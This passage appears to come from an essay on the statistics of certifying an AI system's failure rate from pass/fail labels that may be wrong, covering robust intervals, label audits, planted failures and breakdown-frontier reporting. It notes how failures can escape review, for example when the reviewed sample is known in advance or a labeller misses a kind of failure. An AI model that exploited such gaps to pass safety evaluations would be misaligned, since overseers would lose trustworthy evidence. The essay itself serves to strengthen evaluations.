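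A random review of the recorded passes can detect hidden failures. If 30 failures are hidden among 3,000 passes, a careful review of 300 has a 96% chance of finding at least one. But an adversary who knows in advance which 300 outputs the reviewers will check can hide all the failures among the others, and the reviewers will find none. The evaluator should therefore draw the sample after the labels are final.

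An evaluator can't tell from one wrong label whether it was an accident. If she finds several on review, she can check whether they come from one reviewer, whether they cluster shortly before a decision to stop, and whether false alarms are missing where an honest labeller would have made some. She can guard against an early burst of wrong labels without such evidence by committing to label all 3,000 outputs before she considers a certificate.

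## Can the share of wrong labels be known?

The bound U + ε requires a value for ε. The running example assumes 1%, and the 3,000 labels provide no evidence for or against that value. Wang and Ramdas cite a 1956 result of Bahadur and Savage which implies that no useful interval for a mean exists without some limit on the spread of the data, but they left open whether ε must be known too. Luo and Gao have since shown that the answer depends on the distribution of the data.

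An evaluator who doesn't know the share of bad observations can still assume a ceiling on it, ε_max. An interval that is valid at ε_max is also valid at every smaller share, so the evaluator can safely set ε to ε_max. The remaining question is whether an interval can keep this protection and still become narrower when the actual share is below ε_max.

### When the data have a known shape

Suppose that the observations follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1, except that up to 5% come from some other source. The sample median estimates the mean with an error of order 1/√n + ε, and nobody needs to know ε to compute a median. But an evaluator who doesn't know ε cannot tell how large the error may be. Luo and Gao prove that the best interval valid for every share up to 5% has a width of order

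1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)),

where ε is the actual share. If no observation is corrupted, the second term vanishes and the width still shrinks only like 1/√(log n). Halving an ordinary interval takes four times as many observations. Halving this one means raising n to its fourth power, from a thousand observations to a trillion.

The proof disguises one mean as another. Take a normal distribution with mean r, and choose the 5% of bad observations so that the mixture looks like clean data with mean 0. They would need the density

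20φ(x) − 19φ(x − r),

where φ is the standard normal density. This works wherever the expression is positive, and it is negative only for x above roughly 0.051/r. For r = 0.012 the disguise fails only beyond 4.28 standard deviations, where a million clean observations would put about nine, and the mismatch there is far too small to detect. So an interval that allows for 5% contamination has to reach 0.012 on either side of the true mean, while the ordinary 95% interval reaches 0.002. With a billion observations the ordinary margin falls to 0.00006, but a mean of 0.009 can still pass for 0.

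Luo and Gao's interval uses the same tails in the evaluator's favour. Under Huber contamination, at least 95% of the distribution is genuine, and bad observations cannot remove the genuine ones. About 0.98% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, so at least 0.93% of all observations should exceed θ + 2.33, writing θ for the mean. The value that only 0.27% of the observations exceed must then be higher than θ + 2.33, apart from sampling error, and subtracting 2.33 from it gives an upper limit on θ. In general, they pick a distance t and compute

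(the value exceeded by a share 2(1 − Φ(t)) of the observations) − t + 2/t,

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. The example is t = 3. They take the smallest such limit over a range of t, and construct the lower limit in the same way from the other tail. Larger values of t give tighter limits, but they depend on rarer observations, which the bad ones can outnumber unless ε is small. The interval therefore narrows by itself when the data are cleaner.

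The formula is of little practical use. For a million clean observations, it gives an interval about 0.9 wide, whereas an interval around the median that assumes the full 5% is about 0.26 wide. The new interval would become narrower at around 10⁴⁸ observations. The theorem describes how the best width changes with n and ε but does not determine the constants. When the ceiling on ε is lower, not knowing ε widens the interval less, and at a ceiling of about 1/√n it widens the interval by at most a constant factor.

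The result is much worse for Laplace data, whose tails are heavier than the normal distribution's. The disguise is then perfect for every r up to 0.051, so the width has a floor however much clean data there is. The result is much better for some bounded distributions, such as the average of k uniform variables, where the width shrinks like (1/n + ε)^(1/k). Total variation (TV) contamination also removes the normal distribution's advantage. Two normal distributions with means 0.125 apart are within 5% of each other in TV distance, so an interval with a 5% ceiling must always allow for both means.

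Other kinds of structure can replace a known shape. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) gives an interval for a single regression coefficient that doesn't require knowing ε, which the paper describes as usually unavailable in practice. In that setting only the noise is contaminated, and estimation can succeed even when ε is close to 1.

In *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) extend the normal case to d means at once. The smallest possible region has a diameter of order 1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε)). They construct it by applying one-dimensional limits in every direction and keeping the points that satisfy all of them, which takes time exponential in d. They also give evidence that this running time is inherent to the problem. A statistical query algorithm that achieves a diameter of order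 1/√m needs either exponentially many queries or a level of precision for which the number of observations required is d raised to a power proportional to m.

The paper's algorithm comes close to that limit. It starts from a robust estimate and looks for the smallest share of the data it can discount so that the rest matches a normal distribution around that estimate in mean, variance and higher moments up to a chosen degree. That share determines the radius of the region. Fast methods can estimate the means themselves with the best possible error, even without knowing ε. The result could matter for evaluations that record many continuous, nearly normal scores per output, but a failure rate is a single number based on binary labels.

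### Why pass-or-fail labels are worse off

Pass-or-fail labels have no tails to examine. Their distribution is fully described by the share of failures, and any share could occur with every label correct. Cho and colleagues give the example of a record with 10% failures. It could come from a system that fails on 10% of items, labelled correctly, or from a system that never fails, with 10% of its labels replaced by "failure". If the evaluator's ceiling on the share of wrong labels allows both, her interval must contain 0% and 10% however many labels she collects.

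They also point out an exception that seems to help a clean run, though it again assumes that the labeller catches at least half of the failures. Under Huber contamination with at most half of the labels replaced, the true failure rate is at most twice the recorded rate, so 3,000 passes give a bound of 0.20% even if nothing more is known about ε.

Under TV contamination, the minimum width of the confidence interval depends on ε_max, the ceiling on the share of wrong labels, and not on the actual share. With a ceiling of 5%, the bound for the clean run is 5.10% even if all 3,000 labels are right, because the evaluator cannot show that they are.

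Counting failures in groups gives some information about the share of wrong labels. Cho and colleagues study groups of m labels in which a share ε of the groups is corrupted and the rest are clean. The counts in clean groups follow a binomial distribution, which is close to normal for large m, and the interval can again adapt to the actual ε. An evaluator might recognise a careless reviewer this way if that reviewer flags 40 outputs in 100 and the others flag one or two. But when errors are scattered over all groups at the same rate, the counts are still binomial, with rate q in place of θ, so they don't reveal the errors. At low failure rates, even a wholly corrupted group can go undetected. For example, a reviewer who passes 100 outputs without reading them reports no failures, as do most honest reviewers of a system that fails once in a thousand outputs.

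### Auditing the labels

Experts can estimate ε by re-labeling a random sample of the outputs. Suppose they re-label 300 of the 3,000 and find no wrong label. If the experts are right, ε is at most 0.99% with 95% confidence. The 3,000 recorded passes bound q at 0.10%, also with 95% confidence. Adding the two bounds gives a bound of 1.09% on θ, but with only 90% confidence, because each bound has a 5% chance of failing. Restoring 95% confidence raises the bound on θ to 1.20%, even with the best split of the error probability between the two bounds.

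When every recorded label is a pass, every wrong label is a missed failure, so an audit that estimates the share of wrong labels, ε, also estimates the failure rate, θ. The audit found no errors in 300 labels recorded as passes, so it found no failures. That result alone bounds θ at 0.99% with 95% confidence. Bounding ε first and using it to bound θ gives a higher bound with lower confidence.

Larger audits have the same problem. To certify a failure rate below 0.1% by bounding ε, the evaluator has to show that ε itself is below 0.1%, which takes re-labelling at least 2,995 outputs without finding an error. She could use that many clean labels to certify the failure rate directly, without the original record.

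When the record contains many failures, however, the unaudited labels can tighten the bound. Suppose that 300 of the 3,000 labels say "failure" and that an audit of 300 outputs, 30 of them failures, finds no errors. The audited labels alone give a 95% bound of 13.3%. Adding a bound on ε to a bound on q gives about 12.4%, because the other 2,700 labels help to determine q. This method is a crude version of the estimators that combine clean labels with a judge's labels.

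An audit of a clean run can also be worthwhile if the evaluator does not have to repeat it for each evaluation. Suppose the same labeller worked on ten earlier evaluations, and experts re-labelled 3,000 of those outputs without finding an error. Then ε was at most 0.10%, and if it still is, the bound on θ is 0.20% with 90% confidence. But ε may be higher for a new system. If the earlier systems never failed, a labeller who passes everything would have had a perfect audit, yet would mislabel 1% of outputs from a system that fails on 1% of them.

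It is therefore better to pool failures than outputs. Suppose the earlier evaluations contained 300 true failures and the labeller missed 30. The miss rate is then at most 13.3% with 95% confidence, and dividing the bound on q by 0.867 gives a bound of 0.12% on θ, again with 90% confidence. Moderate changes in the miss rate have little effect on this bound. Even a miss rate of 36%, like the HarmBench classifier's on stories, would raise it only to 0.16%. A new kind of failure that the labeller never flags is a much bigger problem. If it affects 1% of outputs, it adds one percentage point to the true rate without changing the number of flagged failures.

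The other useful case is when the evaluator knows where the errors are. Suppose 2,700 of the outputs are flat refusals and 300 are partial or hedged answers, and experts re-label all 300 partial or hedged answers and find no failures. If no refusal can be a failure, none of the 3,000 outputs is a failure and the bound is 0.10%. If one refusal in a thousand could be a failure that the labeller passed, the bound is about 0.19%. Spending the 300 expert labels this way is far better than spending them on a random sample, but it relies on a claim about refusals that the audit did not test. Testing the claim on 300 random refusals would still leave room for failures in up to 1% of them, so the bound would again be about 1%. The claim has to be justified by the content of the refusals, for example by a rule that counts an output as a refusal only if it matches one of a few fixed sentences that cannot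 contain anything harmful.

### Reporting how much error the conclusion survives

An evaluator who can't justify a value of ε can turn the calculation round and report the largest ε at which her conclusion still holds. If U is the 95% bound on the observed failure rate, the conclusion that θ is below θ0 holds for every ε below

θ0 − U.

With a threshold of 2% and 3,000 passes, this is 2% − 0.10%, or 1.90%. She can state with 95% confidence that either the system fails on less than 2% of outputs or the chance of a wrong label is at least 1.90%. A reader can insert any value of ε, and the 95% confidence holds for all values at once, because every resulting bound is correct whenever q is below U.

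Masten and Poirier (2017) extend this kind of report in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* by relaxing several assumptions together and estimating the boundary beyond which a conclusion no longer follows. An evaluator could do this for a labeller who catches a share a of familiar failures but misses all failures of an unfamiliar kind, which occur in a share δ of outputs. The failure rate is then at most U/a + δ. The largest δ that keeps this bound within the 2% threshold is 1.90% if the labeller catches every familiar failure, 1.80% if the labeller catches half, 1.00% if one in ten, and zero if one in twenty.

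*Stochastic Frontier meets Breakdown Frontier* (2026) applies the approach to estimates of producers' efficiency. The paper estimates efficiency under the standard assumptions, then separately examines how far those assumptions can be relaxed. For a failure rate, this means publishing both the 0.10% bound and the 1.90% tolerance, because a reader can't tell from the certificate alone how fragile it is. Two evaluations with the same clean-label bound can have very different tolerances if they certify different thresholds. If the same 3,000 passes are used to certify a failure rate below 0.1%, the largest tolerable ε is about 0.0002%, or one wrong label in half a million.

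Masten and Poirier warn that a conclusion can be robust by one measure of relaxation and fragile by another. The clean run is a good example, again with a threshold of 2%:

| What may be wrong with the labels | The conclusion holds if |
|---|---|
| Each label may be wrong, depending on the truth | the chance of an error is below 1.90% |
| Someone may change labels after seeing them all | at most 47 of the 3,000 are changed, or 1.6% |
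| Labels may be replaced without regard to the truth | fewer than 95% are replaced |
| The labeller may miss failures at a steady rate | the labeller catches more than 5% of them |

An evaluator could make her conclusion look impressive by reporting that it survives the replacement of 94% of the labels, which would be true under Huber contamination. She should therefore always state the kind of error along with the number.

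The tolerance is also a poor measure of how well the labelling was done, because it can never exceed the threshold and almost equals it when there are many labels. With a 2% threshold and 300,000 passes, it would be 1.999%. An evaluator can also raise it by certifying a higher threshold. And it leaves the hardest judgment to readers, who usually know less about the labeller than the evaluator does. Readers who see that a judge's overall error rate is 3% may reject the certificate, even though most of those errors could be false alarms, which do not invalidate it.

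These are reasons to publish more information alongside the tolerance, which is still worth reporting. Stating an ε of 1% without evidence also leaves the judgment to the reader, and it hides how close the conclusion is to failing. The tolerance at least shows what evidence the evaluator needs. For a 2% threshold, she has to show that missed failures make up less than 1.90% of outputs, which she could do with 300 clean labels and no failures among them. For a 0.1% threshold, no realistic audit of labels could provide enough evidence, so she should collect more outputs or choose a different threshold.

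### What would justify a stated ε

An evaluator who states a value should say whether it limits the chance of an error on each label, the average over the run, or the number of changed labels. She should also choose the value before seeing the results, since otherwise she can pick one that lets the system pass.

Planting known failures among the outputs gives the most direct evidence of the labeller's TPR. If the labeller catches all 60 planted failures without knowing which outputs they are, the TPR on failures of that kind is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. The bound for the clean run is then 0.105%, with 90% confidence. Planting failures takes much less work than re-labelling thousands of passes, because every planted item tests the labeller on a failure, while a random output from a good system is almost never a failure.

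Planting failures can overstate the TPR, because people tend to plant failures they recognise, and the labeller probably recognises those too. Real failures from earlier versions of the same system are better, as are failures written by people who have not seen the labelling instructions. The evaluator should report the TPR for each kind of failure separately, because an average over many easy failures can hide a kind that the labeller always misses. She also needs an argument about the kinds she did not plant. If she believes they occur in fewer than 0.5% of outputs, she should add 0.5% to the bound and explain why she believes this.
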